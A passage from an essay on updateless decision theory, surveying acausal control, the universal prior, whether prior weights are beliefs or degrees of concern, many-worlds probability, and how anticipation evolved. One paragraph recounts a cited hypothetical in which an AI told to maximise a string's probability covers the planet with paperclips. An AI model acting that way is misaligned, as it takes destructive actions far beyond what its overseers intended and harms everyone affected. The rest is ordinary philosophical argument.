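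Nesov placed all of this inside one possible world, which is clearly right about a threat that works. The bully expects a fight and stays away, so the victim benefits in the same history. But Slepnev's advice was about what to do "if a bully attacks you", and by then the threat has failed. If nobody else is watching and the victim will never meet another bully, hitting back doesn't benefit her in that history. The policy then benefits her only in the first column of the table, where the bully reads her correctly and she never has to fight.

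If each history counts as a world, the victim is much like the person who pays Omega, because she accepts a worse outcome in one world so that things go better in another. If each program counts as a world, the answer depends on where the bully's mistakes come from. If the program includes a chance process that makes him misread one person in five, all of this still happens within a single world. But if he misread her because he had slept badly, and that followed from how the world began, then the worlds where he slept well are different programs. Nesov's treatment of the coin supports this second way of counting, so by his standard the retaliation would be acausal control after all, provided that the bully's prediction depends on her decision.

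The two cases still differ in what the person knows. Omega tells you that the coin came up tails, and that is true whether you pay or refuse. The victim of an attack can't tell whether the bully has misread her until she knows how she will respond, because he was wrong if she is going to fight and right if she is going to submit. Her decision determines whether he attacks in the worlds where he reads people correctly. It doesn't cause him to misread her, and the weight of a mistake remains 0.2. If he never made mistakes, he could not attack someone who would fight, so a victim who decided to fight when attacked would have to conclude that she had misunderstood her situation.

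If she faces many bullies, none of whom hears about the others, she gets the benefit of hitting back within her own history. Over a hundred such meetings, she can expect twenty attacks and a loss of 320 if she always hits back, compared with eighty attacks and a loss of 800 if she always submits. Each time her threat fails to deter an attack, she still loses 6 more than she would by submitting, but she also lives through the meetings in which the same policy protects her. Nesov ruled out such repetition in the mugging by making the deal unique. Most real victims fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how many more times somebody will try to predict them.

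Critics of UDT think that the victim should base her decision on what she can see. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He argues that it is rational to take both because you are certain to get $1,000 more that way, even though nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. By the same reasoning, the victim should submit once she has been attacked, even though people who would submit are attacked more often.

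A commenter on *Coherent Care*, a post that defends the appeal of UDT, proposes a compromise for the transparent boxes. You take one box if you see that both are full, but take both if you see that the large one is empty, because you are then "off the path of prediction". This works if the predictor fills the large box according to what you would do on seeing it full. Your response to an empty box then has no influence on whether it is empty, so you may as well take the thousand. The compromise doesn't help the victim, because the bully is trying to predict what she would do after an attack. If she would fight except when he has already attacked, her policy is to submit.

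*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains such choices without referring to other worlds. It treats them as cooperation with one's past self, and claims that this yields the same recommendations while sounding much less absurd. On this reading, the victim hits back because her earlier self, who expected to lose 3.2 instead of 8, would have wanted her to. This account naturally fits someone who has made a resolution and keeps it. It is less convincing for a victim who never thought about bullies until one attacked her, because she had no earlier plan to honour. She would have to cooperate with what her past self would have wanted, and it is hard to see why that should bind her if she cares only about what happens from now on.

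### Can an agent control the prior?

So far the weights have stayed fixed, but *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) describes an agent that appears to change them. The post concerns the universal prior, which assigns a probability to every finite string of bits. A string's probability is roughly the chance that a computer would print it if it ran a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit, so short programs are likelier than long ones. The definition covers all possible programs, including some that contain the agent. The agent's decisions help determine what those programs print, and therefore how probable some strings are.

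A miniature version with three programs shows what is going on.

| Program | Weight | What it prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | Always A |
| 10 | 1/4 | Always B |
| 11 | 1/4 | Whatever the agent chooses |

The string B has probability 1/4 if the agent chooses A and 1/2 if it chooses B. Choosing B therefore doubles the string's probability, but it doesn't change the weights of the three programs, which depend only on their lengths. Programs produce strings, just as they produce histories, and an agent can control the total weight of the programs that produce a given string without controlling the weight of any program.

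The post's preferred description is that the agent in effect picks from several possible priors instead of facing a fixed one. This is a fair description before the agent decides, when it cannot yet tell which distribution over strings the definition yields. But the agent cannot make a world likelier just by wishing. It has to act in the worlds that contain the agent to raise a string's probability. In the post's example, someone asks a powerful AI to maximise the probability of a string that describes a paperclip. The AI finds our world among the programs, finds itself running there, and covers the planet with paperclips.

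One commenter doubted that this control would have much effect. A program that prints the string has to generate a universe and then find the string within it, and describing how to find it may take more bits than describing the universe and the string together. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so the agent might control our world completely and still hardly affect the string's probability.

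Such an agent can also have goals that the weighted sum cannot express. The post mentions an agent that tries to balance paperclips and staples across all the programs by minimizing the difference between the probabilities of two strings. The value of more paperclips in one world then depends on how many staples there are in the others, so the worlds cannot be valued separately. Wei Dai's original formulation allows such preferences.

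An agent can also change its mind about the weights without controlling them. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. As a reader of *Another attempt to explain UDT* pointed out, people who give heads and tails equal weight in the mugging are relying on their own uncertainty about that prior, because they see no reason for it to favour either side. If they later found a shorter program for the heads world, they would have to give it more weight, and paying Omega would look even better. They would have corrected their estimate of the prior, which stays the same whether or not they pay the $100.

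## Are the weights on possible worlds beliefs or degrees of concern?

In the updateless rule, a decision never changes the weights on possible worlds, but the formula doesn't specify what those weights measure. Most people would interpret them as beliefs, so that the traveller in the windowless hotel room gives rain a weight of one quarter because she thinks it is probably dry. Wei Dai came to suspect that the weights instead express how much an agent cares about each world.

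### Wei Dai's four readings

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai listed four interpretations he had considered or held. In the one he took to be mainstream, only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. He thought it arbitrary that any particular world should be the real one. Most possible worlds contain no life, so we would also have been very lucky that the real one does. And since we know nothing about how one world gets to be real, we have no basis for choosing the weights.

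Alternatively, all possible worlds are real, and the weights are my beliefs about which one I am in. But before I observe anything, I have no reason to think that I am in one world rather than another. That suggests equal weights, which are impossible if there are infinitely many worlds, because they would add up to more than 1 if they were positive and to 0 if they were zero.

Wei Dai also considered the idea that worlds are real to different degrees. A world's weight is then a fact about the world itself: its share of reality, which contributors to LessWrong call its measure or "reality fluid". But it again seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we have no information about what determines their shares.

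On the remaining reading, all possible worlds are real, and the weights are how much I care about each one. These weights are arbitrary too, but Wei Dai thought this might matter less, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admitted that one could also describe this as classifying another hard problem under "values", where it may never be solved.

Wei Dai thought arbitrariness was the main problem for all four readings. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any definite set of weights contains some information. The universal prior favours short programs, for example, but a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. One could reply that evolution built useful information into our genes before we observed anything. He answered that we can trust this information only so far as evolution resembled learning from evidence, and that such learning would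 also have needed a prior. He leaned towards the concern reading because arbitrariness is less of a problem for it than for the others.

A reader objected that treating the weights as degrees of concern tolerates too much. If no fact settles which world is real, he asked, why not adopt a prior on which everything turns out as he would like? One answer was that he doesn't in fact care only about such worlds. If he wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets even after being given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, he already cares more about worlds with simple, regular laws. The reader replied that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed, which he took as evidence that his future experience would also follow simple laws. But his memories cannot justify that expectation by themselves, because they fit equally well with a world where wishes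 start to come true tomorrow.

### What choices can reveal

You might hope to find out whether a person's weights are beliefs or degrees of concern by offering her bets. Suppose two agents differ in the weights they give to two possible worlds, A and B, and in how much a dollar is worth to them.

| | World A: weight × value of a dollar | World B: weight × value of a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
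| Second agent | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |

Both agents will accept a bet that pays $3 in A and costs $2 in B, since it is worth 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 to each of them. They will agree about every other bet too, because only the products of weight and value matter. You can multiply a world's weight by any positive number and divide the values in that world by the same number without changing any choice. The sum in the updateless rule has the same property, so an agent's choices of policy cannot reveal its weights and values separately.

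To separate them, you need a further assumption, such as that a dollar is worth the same in both worlds. Only the second agent's numbers satisfy it, so the weights must be 0.5 and 0.5. The statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory uses an assumption of this kind to derive unique probabilities from an agent's preferences. It assigns values to consequences, such as winning $10, and probabilities to states of the world. But if the first agent really thinks that A is four times as likely and that she would need money more in B, the assumption misrepresents her.

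In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) considers bets on hyperinflation. Someone may prefer a dollar if there is no hyperinflation to ten dollars if there is, because hyperinflation would leave ten dollars worth very little. He suggests a prize whose value stays constant, a happy new planet so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. If you would be equally glad for the planet to appear in the event of hyperinflation or on a random draw with a 10 per cent chance, your probability of hyperinflation is 10 per cent. This method still fails for some questions. In a bet on whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside it. In a bet on how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less if the universe is crowded.

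Matolcsi also uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show how a probability can depend on a value judgement. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she can choose between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate with probability *p*. Her probability of heads can be measured as the *p* at which she is indifferent between the two. If she values forgotten chocolates in full, the first option is worth 0.5 chocolates on average and the second 1.5*p*, so she is indifferent when *p* is one third. If she thinks eating two chocolates and forgetting both is no better than eating one, she is indifferent when *p* is about 0.382.

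A prize of constant value can at best determine the size of the weights. Suppose it shows that someone gives world A a weight of 0.8 and world B a weight of 0.2, so that she would exchange one happy planet in A for four in B. She may think that A is probably the real world, or she may think that both are real and care four times as much about A. She would make the same exchange in either case, so to tell which it is, you would have to know something besides her choices, such as whether she thinks B exists or what she expects to experience.

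### Caring about branches

Philosophers of physics have argued about much the same question since Hugh Everett proposed the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics in 1957. On this view, when a measurement could give several results, all of them occur, each on a different branch of the universe. Each branch has a weight, which physicists calculate by squaring the size of a number called its amplitude. In standard quantum mechanics, only one result occurs, and under the *Born rule* the probability of each possible result equals this weight. If every result is certain to occur, it is unclear what the weight could be the probability of.

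In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) argued that the weights are the degrees to which a rational person cares about her future branches. Suppose Alice measures a particle's spin, and one of her successors will see "up" and another "down". The philosopher Simon Saunders had argued that Alice should expect to see one of these results without knowing which, because we don't know what it would be to anticipate seeing both at once. Greaves replied that Alice already knows everything there is to know. She will see "up" and she will see "down", though no successor will see both, and there is no further fact about which successor will really be her.

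Alice still needs a way to weigh her successors' interests against each other. If she signs a form, her spin-down successor will get chocolate and her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates. If the chocolate is as good as the olives are bad, then on Greaves's view she should sign when the spin-down branch has the greater weight. This is Wei Dai's concern reading applied to the branches of one physical universe.

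The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational person who believes in many worlds must follow the Born rule. Wallace (2009) developed this argument into a rigorous proof in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. He noted that ordinary decision theory allows an agent to give a probability of 99/100 to heads on an apparently fair coin. Most philosophers postulate that people should match their beliefs to the objective probabilities they know, but Wallace claimed that the corresponding rule for branches can be proved. He also noted that a person who follows this rule would make the same choices as someone in a single world who treated the Born rule's weights as objective probabilities.

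The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose "up" and "down" have equal weight, and Alice can play a game that rewards her for "up" or one that rewards her for "down". She cares only about the reward, so she won't mind if someone erases the record of the spin afterwards. Both games then lead to the same final state, with a reward on one branch and none on another of equal weight. Wallace concluded that she should be indifferent between the two games.

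The argument needs another step when the weights are unequal. Suppose "up" has a weight of two thirds. An experimenter can measure the spin through a second system that splits the "up" branch in two, leaving three branches with a weight of one third each. Alice should care equally about these three, so "up" should count twice as much as "down". Deutsch's version of the argument then assumes that a rational person doesn't mind how the experimenter measures the spin, so "up" should count twice as much even when it occupies only one branch.

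Someone who cares equally about all her successors would reject that last step, because the two methods give her different numbers of successors. Greaves answered that branches have no definite number, since the physics does not fix how finely to divide them. But she thought that, without uncertainty, the assumption about methods of measurement lacks a good justification. She concluded that believers in many worlds have to accept the Born rule as something close to a basic principle of rational concern. She compared this to caring about one's own future, which seems reasonable even though there is no compelling argument for it.

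Wallace's 2009 proof derives the disputed equivalence from other premises. A revised version of *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) covers this proof and counts ten premises: four about which acts are available, two general principles of rationality, and four specific to many worlds. It objects that Wallace has shown only that his assumptions imply the Born rule. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) examines the same axioms and also denies that the proof makes it rational to decide by the Born rule.

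In *Probability in the Everett World* (2006), the philosopher Huw Price attacked the symmetry argument with an imaginary Heretic. She accepts that "up" and "down" have equal physical weight but counts them as one third and two thirds when she decides. She therefore prefers the game that rewards "down", even if the record is erased afterwards. Price argued that the proof excludes her only if it already assumes that the physical weights are the right ones to use. Her preference makes sense if she thinks she is more likely to find herself on the "down" branch. It is harder to understand if the weights express only concern for her successors. Once the record is erased, both games leave her with the same successors and the same rewards, so to prefer one she would have to care about how a branch came about.

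Price made a more troubling objection in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), where he gave Greaves's view "two cheers". He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg at Bondi Beach and a clinic offers him a new one. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the copy's good leg, and leave the copy legless in another ward. He would be much less happy to gain a leg this way than by taking a small risk himself, and hearing that the other ward is on a branch with very low weight wouldn't reassure him.

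According to Price, people ordinarily ignore an unlikely misfortune because they are confident that nobody will suffer it. In a branching universe somebody certainly will, and a low weight does not make the pain less real. Greaves had suggested that there is less of a successor on a low-weight branch, although that successor is fully real. Price could not see why his concern for another person's welfare should depend on how much of that person there is. Wei Dai's idea that some worlds are more real than others raises the same difficulty, because even if reality came in degrees, its defenders would still have to explain why people should care less about suffering in a less real world.

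It is also not obvious that someone who cares about many branches should add up their welfare, however she weights it. Price imagines a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second will, but many people would call it unjust. Someone who cares about fairness between branches could reject any weighted sum for a similar reason. If the weights are degrees of concern, the updateless rule is open to the same objection.

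If weights are only degrees of concern, it is also unclear how evidence could bear on them. Greaves argued that someone who cares about branches by weight should still treat experimental results as evidence for quantum mechanics, because other ways of revising her beliefs would lead her to accept bets that lose money on every branch. She conceded that this argument doesn't apply to someone who considers the results irrelevant. Price described such a person, who sees a quantum coin land heads, reasons that it landed tails on another branch, and concludes that everything happened as he had predicted, so he learns nothing about the weights however many results he records.

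Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, calls Deutsch and Wallace's approach the dominant one of recent times, but maintains that the many-worlds interpretation still has to explain both how probability makes sense and why it follows the Born rule. He goes on to defend his own solution, based on a version of quantum mechanics that treats past and future alike, so his survey is not neutral.

The view that the weights are degrees of concern is harder to defend for possible worlds than for branches. Every branch has a weight given by physics, and people can disagree about whether to care in proportion to it. But no physical theory assigns weights to worlds with different laws, and we cannot derive them from the symmetry argument, because no experiment turns one such world into another.

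### Probability without other worlds

Slepnev wanted an account of probability that didn't involve caring. In *What a reduction of “probability” probably looks like* (2010), he imagined a single deterministic world whose physical laws read digits from a tape outside it. A pseudorandom number generator has filled the tape with ones and zeroes, and the next few digits determine how each coin toss lands. A fair coin comes up heads half the time in the long run, and creatures who cannot compute the digits will find it useful to think in probabilities.

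These probabilities describe real frequencies, so they are correct whatever anyone chooses or cares about. The fairness of the coin is a mathematical property of the coin and the tape. Slepnev offered the example as an alternative to Wei Dai's degrees of caring, but Wei Dai replied that he had asked a different question. The example explains why creatures who cannot calculate the next digit should use probabilities. He had asked why we think one kind of universe is more likely than another to exist, or to be the one we are in. We cannot answer that with frequencies within one world, because possible worlds do not occur one after another like coin tosses.

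Slepnev's account explains how someone could learn what to expect. In the world he describes, a gambler who has watched thousands of tosses can expect heads about half the time, whatever she cares about. Such expectations are harder to explain if the weights are degrees of concern.

### The lottery objection

In July 2010, Nesov first suggested on LessWrong that we anticipate certain events because they belong to the part of reality that we value and can influence. A commenter objected that nobody could gain special powers by changing how much they care about some of their future selves. Nesov replied that you cannot change your preference, since the changed preference would no longer be yours.

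The commenter answered that preferences are more malleable than that. He imagined a superintelligence altering his brain until he gave much more weight to versions of himself that win each day's lottery. It could do this so gradually that he would notice no bigger changes than those he had already gone through in life. If he knew this was coming, he would expect to be severely disappointed by each draw, not to start winning.

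Suppose a ticket costs $1, the prize is $1,000, and the winning branches have one ten-thousandth of the total physical weight. Before the alteration, a ticket is worth ten cents to him, so he doesn't buy one. If half of his concern then goes to the winning branches, a ticket is worth $500 to him and he buys one every day. Someone who saw only his purchases might think he expected to win, even though the versions of him who lose each draw have 99.99 per cent of the physical weight.

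Nesov's reply explains why the commenter has no reason to want the alteration. By his present preferences, the alteration would only make his successors waste money. But the reply doesn't explain what the altered man should expect, because he would have the new preferences whether or not they count as his own. Elsewhere in the discussion, Nesov said that changing what you anticipate would not change what will actually happen, since everything happens in some sense and you only care about different things to different degrees. He could add that the commenter's prediction of disappointment also relies on a weighting, since the commenter wins in some branches and can call disappointment the normal result only by giving more weight to the branches where he loses.

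The commenter saw that weighting as part of physics, independent of what anyone cares about. Nesov allowed that such a measure might be an independent part of physical law and might closely match the weights people use. He still held that an agent should decide by its own prior, even where it differs from the physical measure.

The objection shows that anticipation cannot simply follow concern, as Nesov acknowledged when he corrected himself in the exchange with Slepnev. It does not refute the view that the weights in a decision are degrees of concern, since the altered man may be acting perfectly well by his own values. But it makes Nesov's other remark in that exchange, that anticipation is all about assigning probability to possible worlds, harder to understand. If those probabilities are the weights in the updateless rule, and the weights are degrees of concern, then anticipation follows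 concern after all. Nesov can avoid this only by distinguishing two sets of weights, one for deciding and one for anticipating. He had already suggested in July that anticipation gives only a rough outline of a person's prior and is sometimes systematically wrong. The altered lottery player would need both sets, because he would decide by weights that favour winning but expect to lose, given his experience of past draws.

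## Did anticipation evolve to follow causal control, and should it?

The altered lottery player decides by one set of weights and anticipates by another. Nesov thought everyone does something similar, though less extreme, because evolution shaped what people anticipate for reasons that need not match what they care about. He argued this in a few sentences, which expand into six steps.

1. Anticipation is a faculty that evolved because it helped our ancestors to plan.
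2. Natural selection works through causes within one world. A trait spreads in a world only if its physical effects there leave its bearers with more descendants.
3. Selection therefore fitted anticipation to what our ancestors could influence physically. It could not fit anticipation to acausal control, the control of one possible world from another.
4. So we do not anticipate the results of acausal control.
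5. What a faculty evolved to do does not determine what is good, and we can care about things we do not anticipate.
6. So anticipation, like hunger, is real but no guide to what matters.

Nesov gave no evidence about how anticipation actually evolved, so the argument depends on general facts about selection.

### What Nesov corrected

In his July 2010 version, Nesov tied anticipation to what we value as well as to what we can influence. By valuing something he seems to have meant caring how it turns out, which can include dreading it. He concluded that the laws of physics would be a projection of our preferences, which we have because we evolved to act within those laws. Observations could only help you find out what your own prior had been, and would not be evidence about the world. Nesov said that the idea could not be right.

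His later correction removed value from the account. Suppose a woman plants an oak for her great-great-grandchildren. She cares about them and can affect their lives, but she doesn't anticipate sitting in the oak's shade. The July version implies that she should, because the shade belongs to a part of reality she values and can plan for. The corrected version lets her care about something she will never experience. But it still describes anticipation as being about what we can control, and she controls whether there will be any shade.

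The correction kept the claim that anticipation explains why we find particle physics as it is. Evolution cannot explain physics in the ordinary sense, because nothing could evolve before there were laws of physics. At most, it could explain why creatures in a world with these laws ignore worlds with other laws. Similarly, a frog's evolution can explain why its eyes respond to flies, but not why flies exist.

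### Rescue simulations

Nesov's July comment was a reply to another contributor's puzzle about *rescue simulations*. If people one day build a benevolent, superintelligent AI, it could not undo past suffering, but it could run many simulations of history in which disasters do not happen. Anyone facing a disaster might then wonder whether she is in one of these simulations and has nothing to fear. The contributor offered this as a reductio ad absurdum of people's hopes and fears about future superintelligences.

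The life-extension advocate Alexey Turchin defends such a hope in *Back to the Future*. Suppose a sailor is drowning, and a future AI creates a thousand copies of her next moment in which somebody pulls her out. The original and the copies all remember her life up to now. If she is equally likely to continue as any of them, her chance of rescue is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. The original is still drowning a moment later, so the AI repeats the procedure for that moment and each one after it.

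The same reasoning would make every real misfortune strong evidence about the future. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will run a thousand rescue simulations for every accident, and then you break your leg. If the simulations will exist, the chance of finding yourself with a broken leg was only 1 in 1,001, so your probability that anyone will ever run them should fall to about 0.1 per cent. The contributor raised this consequence too, and it is hard to believe that you could learn so much about distant technology from breaking your leg.

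On Nesov's view, the sailor does not anticipate rescue. People anticipate only a tiny part of what is possible or even likely, and he thought that rescue simulations probably fall outside it, though he didn't think this made them improbable if somebody actually builds them. If the sailor never had reason to anticipate rescue, she learns nothing about future AI when no rescue comes. Nesov treated whether the simulations are worth running as a separate question. They would do some good, though the AI might do more with the same resources. They would not change the fact that the original sailor drowned, since not even a superintelligence can change a fact.

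Evolution can explain why the sailor doesn't anticipate rescue. Suppose some of our ancestors expected it, and so took less care near deep water. They would have drowned more often in this world, and any copies who survived in a simulation would have left no children here. Selection would have eliminated their expectation just as quickly whether or not the simulations existed. This supports Nesov's account of why people lack such expectations, but it also means that their absence is no evidence about whether they would be correct.

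### Eclipses and afterlives

People anticipate eclipses, which nobody can control, so Nesov was wrong if he meant that we anticipate only the events we can influence. But an animal needs to foresee events it can't control in order to choose its own actions well. For example, a herder who expects an eclipse can bring the goats in before it gets dark.

It is harder to explain in this way why a condemned man anticipates the drop as he walks to the gallows, when nothing he does will make any difference. Nesov could reply that selection produced a general faculty, which produces expectations whether or not each one is useful. His claim would then be about whole worlds, that we anticipate events in the world where our ancestors could act and in no other. "World" would have to mean a set of rules rather than a single history, because people routinely anticipate both rain and sunshine tomorrow as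 possibilities, and these belong to different histories.

This version of the claim is compatible with eclipses and gallows, but it is hard to test because everyone's experience comes from the world where our ancestors lived. Belief in an afterlife may offer a test, since many people have sincerely expected to wake in heaven, though nothing that happened to their ancestors there could have affected how many descendants they left here. Nesov could reply that these people are using anticipation beyond the range it evolved for, or that they imagine reaching heaven by ordinary means, because God sees how they behave. On either reply, people can still come to anticipate things that selection never fitted them to anticipate. Someone who came to believe in rescue simulations might learn to anticipate rescue in the same way. Nesov's argument therefore shows at most that evolution did not build anticipation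 of acausal control into us, which is weaker than his conclusion that we do not anticipate it.

### What selection can favour

Selection can also favour a trait when the act it leads to brings no benefit, as in Slepnev's joke about undiscovered pheromones. An animal gains nothing by fighting a rival that its scent failed to deter, but whether the trait spreads depends on how all its carriers fare, including those whose rivals stayed away.

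Against the bully who reads people correctly 80 per cent of the time, people who would fight lose an average of 3.2 per encounter, and people who would submit lose 8. If people who lose more have fewer children, readiness to fight will spread, even though anyone the bully attacks loses less by submitting.

In this respect, selection resembles updateless decision theory, since a trait's success depends on its average result over many situations. But unlike updateless decision theory, selection is not affected by benefits in another world. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, someone who pays loses $100 in this world, and the $10,000 in the other world could not help them raise children here. A gene for paying would therefore die out, given enough such demands. Nesov was right that selection cannot favour sensitivity to acausal control in his narrow sense, but this argument does not apply to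 benefits that occur in this world without being caused by the act.

Even when selection favours a disposition, the animal need not anticipate the benefit. A hedgehog's spines protect it whether or not it expects foxes to keep away. Similarly, if anger already works as a commitment device, a victim can be ready to hit back without expecting to gain by it. Slepnev's point about pheromones would therefore support his advice about bullies better than it supports his report that he anticipates acausal control.

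### How far does the comparison with hunger go?

A complete account of how anticipation evolved would not settle what it should track. People presumably learned to count because it helped them keep track of a few animals or enemies, but arithmetic is also true of numbers their ancestors never had any use for. Hunger makes people want more sugar than is good for them, and they know this because they can study nutrition separately from hunger. To judge whether anticipation misleads us, we also need a standard independent of it.

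Anticipation, unlike hunger, can be accurate or inaccurate. A patient who anticipates pain from an injection and feels none was wrong, whereas someone who is hungry and gets no food has not made a mistake. Nesov may be right that anticipation doesn't answer questions about goodness, but people could still rely on it for prediction, as they do with a barometer.

Nesov could answer, as he could about the lottery player, that an expectation is right or wrong only relative to some weighting of worlds. He wanted agents to decide by their own priors, so on his view people should use anticipation as a rule of thumb and rely on the prior itself wherever they can work it out.

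Contributors to LessWrong also discussed whether anyone would give up anticipation if it turned out to be irrational. Yudkowsky thought nobody would have to decide to, because anyone who understood why the idea was nonsense would find that they no longer had it. Another contributor doubted that human minds are so flexible, given how little foresight evolution has. One reply was that people might keep anticipation because they valued it for its own sake, even if it no longer helped them decide. Hunger is a good comparison, since many people who could live on nutrient pills would still want to enjoy their dinner.

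### Does physics supply the right weights?

The commenter who raised the lottery objection thought that anticipation should match the Born rule's weights, which he took to be the measure that the symmetries of quantum mechanics single out. Agents whose anticipation matches this measure make better decisions, as judged by the measure itself. He concluded that the vast majority of evolved creatures, weighted by the same measure, will have anticipations that match it.

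Counting by measure matters, as a simple example shows. Suppose that each season a quantum event puts food on the left side of a valley with weight 0.9 or on the right side with weight 0.1. A creature survives if it finds food in at least eight of ten seasons. Food can appear in 1,024 sequences of left and right over those ten seasons.

| | Creatures that always go left | Creatures that always go right |
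|---|---|---|
| Share of the total measure where they survive | 93% | 0.00004% |
| Share of the 1,024 sequences where they survive | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Weighted by measure, nearly all the survivors expect food on the left. If every sequence counts equally, neither kind does better. The commenter therefore used the measure to show that most evolved creatures anticipate in line with the measure. That is reasonable if the measure determines what is common, but it gives someone who doubts this no reason to change her mind. In a related discussion, another contributor observed that physicists can calculate how a quantum state evolves without mentioning the measure, and need it only to predict what people will experience.

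Mark Rubin argued in *Explanation, Evolution and Subjective Probability in Everett Quantum Mechanics with Positive Preclusion* (2009) that this is a serious problem for the many-worlds interpretation. Some branches contain organisms that expect what the Born rule predicts and usually see it happen. Others contain organisms with different expectations that also come true, like the creatures that went right for ten lucky seasons. On other branches, organisms are constantly surprised. We would call the strange branches improbable, but their inhabitants could say the same about ours. Rubin thought that without objective probability, the most anyone can say is "This is how we are."

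Rubin's solution, *positive preclusion*, changes the theory so that outcomes with less than some tiny positive weight do not occur. He then assumes that the weight for the evolution of creatures with badly wrong expectations is below this threshold, so no such creatures exist. In the valley, the creatures that go right survive ten seasons with a weight of about four in ten million. If they had to survive ten such periods in a row, the weight would fall to about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁵. Rubin describes this as a new theory that observation could refute. It would be false if somebody calculated the weight for the evolution of such a species and then observed an event with an even lower weight.

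Positive preclusion also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. The most likely exact history of the valley has food on the left every season, but after 1,500 seasons its weight is only about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹. A threshold high enough to exclude the creatures that go right for a hundred seasons would therefore eventually exclude every exact history. Rubin's rule can work only for broadly described events, such as the evolution of a species that expects food on the right.

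The physicist Adrian Kent makes a more general criticism in *One world versus many* (2009). He argues that, without ad hoc postulates, no known version of many-worlds theory can explain why our evolutionary history looks typical by the Born rule. He uses toy models of branching worlds to show that branches can have weights that play no part in rational decisions or in confirming theories. Assigning a number to each branch therefore doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to expect the branches with larger numbers.

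Kent thinks that one-world theories are better off because only one of the possible histories occurs in them, so scientists can test such a theory by checking whether the history they observe is typical of what it predicts. He also suggests a way to do this without fundamental probabilities. A theory could include a long string of unspecified binary digits and a rule for how those digits determine what happens. Scientists would compare such theories by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. The idea resembles Slepnev's world that reads digits from a tape. Kent maintains that his proposal has no many-worlds counterpart.

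Kent's criticism applies to the commenter's claim that evolved anticipation matches an objective measure. The claim assumes that the measure determines which creatures are typical, which is what Kent says many-worlds theorists have failed to explain. The commenter could meet the criticism by postulating the measure as an additional law of physics, but then that law, rather than evolution, would establish the connection between measure and anticipation.

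Kent's criticism weakens Nesov's argument that selection could not have shaped anticipation to follow acausal control much less, because that argument concerns what happened to our ancestors in one history and holds whether or not other histories exist. The criticism is more relevant to Nesov's suggestion that evolved anticipation explains why we find particle physics as it is, because creatures in other worlds would have evolved to anticipate different physics. Nesov could accept Rubin's "This is how we are", since he treated anticipation as a local feature of creatures like us and never claimed that we are typical.

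On Nesov's account, evolution fits anticipation to the past of a creature's own world, so the creatures that have always found food on the right anticipate food there next season too. By the measure, however, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding none. They seem mistaken, like a gambler who trusts a run of luck. Calling them mistaken requires a standard beyond their own past and preferences, which is a good reason to want an objective measure even if evolution cannot supply one.

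Even with a measure on branches, we still need a rule for counting copies. The commenter admitted that he didn't know whether two identical simulations of him, running at the same time, would differ from one, or when one would become two if somebody gradually pulled apart a pair of matching circuit boards. Turchin assumes that only the number of copies matters, except that copies on different quantum branches count in proportion to the weight of their branch. Suppose the AI gets built only on later branches with a total weight of one in a million. The sailor's thousand copies then count for 0.001 against 1 for the original, and her chance of rescue drops from 99.9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. By this calculation, she should expect to drown even if she accepts everything Turchin says about identity.

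### Anticipation and personal continuity

Anticipation seems to follow the continuity of a person's life more closely than it follows control. A man about to be hanged anticipates the drop, which he will experience but cannot control. A woman who plants an oak controls whether there will be shade, but she doesn't anticipate sitting in it if she will die before the tree gives any.

Theodore Sider's *Asymmetric personal identity* (2018) builds on David Velleman's view that when we care about survival, we mainly want to know "how much of the future we are in a position to anticipate experiencing". For Velleman, anticipating an experience involves more than believing it will happen to you. A patient who anticipates the dentist's needle imagines feeling it and expects that when he feels it, he will remember having imagined it.

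Sider argues that a person can be connected to his past without being connected in the same way to his future. His example adapts Walter Mitty, the suburban daydreamer in a story by James Thurber. Mitty dreams every day of being a caped crime-fighter, and every night he gets up and really fights crime. At night he remembers his days, but during the day he remembers nothing of his nights. Sider judges that the crime-fighter was the suburban man earlier that day, but that the suburban man will not be the crime-fighter. If the suburban man were told the whole story, he would think of the crime-fighter as a lucky stranger using his body to live out his dream. Memory gives the later man a reason to regard the earlier one as himself, but it doesn't give the earlier man a reason to look forward to the later one's experiences.

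Mitty's case also separates continuity from control. Sider thinks that if Mitty tried by day to form intentions for the night, it would come to feel like "sending instructions out into the dark". He suspects it would feel this way even if the instructions worked and Mitty knew it, though he allows that others may disagree. If he is right, Mitty would have causal control over his nights but still be unable to anticipate them.

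Turchin's argument about rescue relies on a theory of identity in which a person's next moment is any moment that includes a memory of the present one, whatever produced it. If Sider is right, a rescued copy may be right to say that she was the drowning sailor, but it doesn't follow that the sailor should anticipate being the copy, which Turchin's argument also requires.

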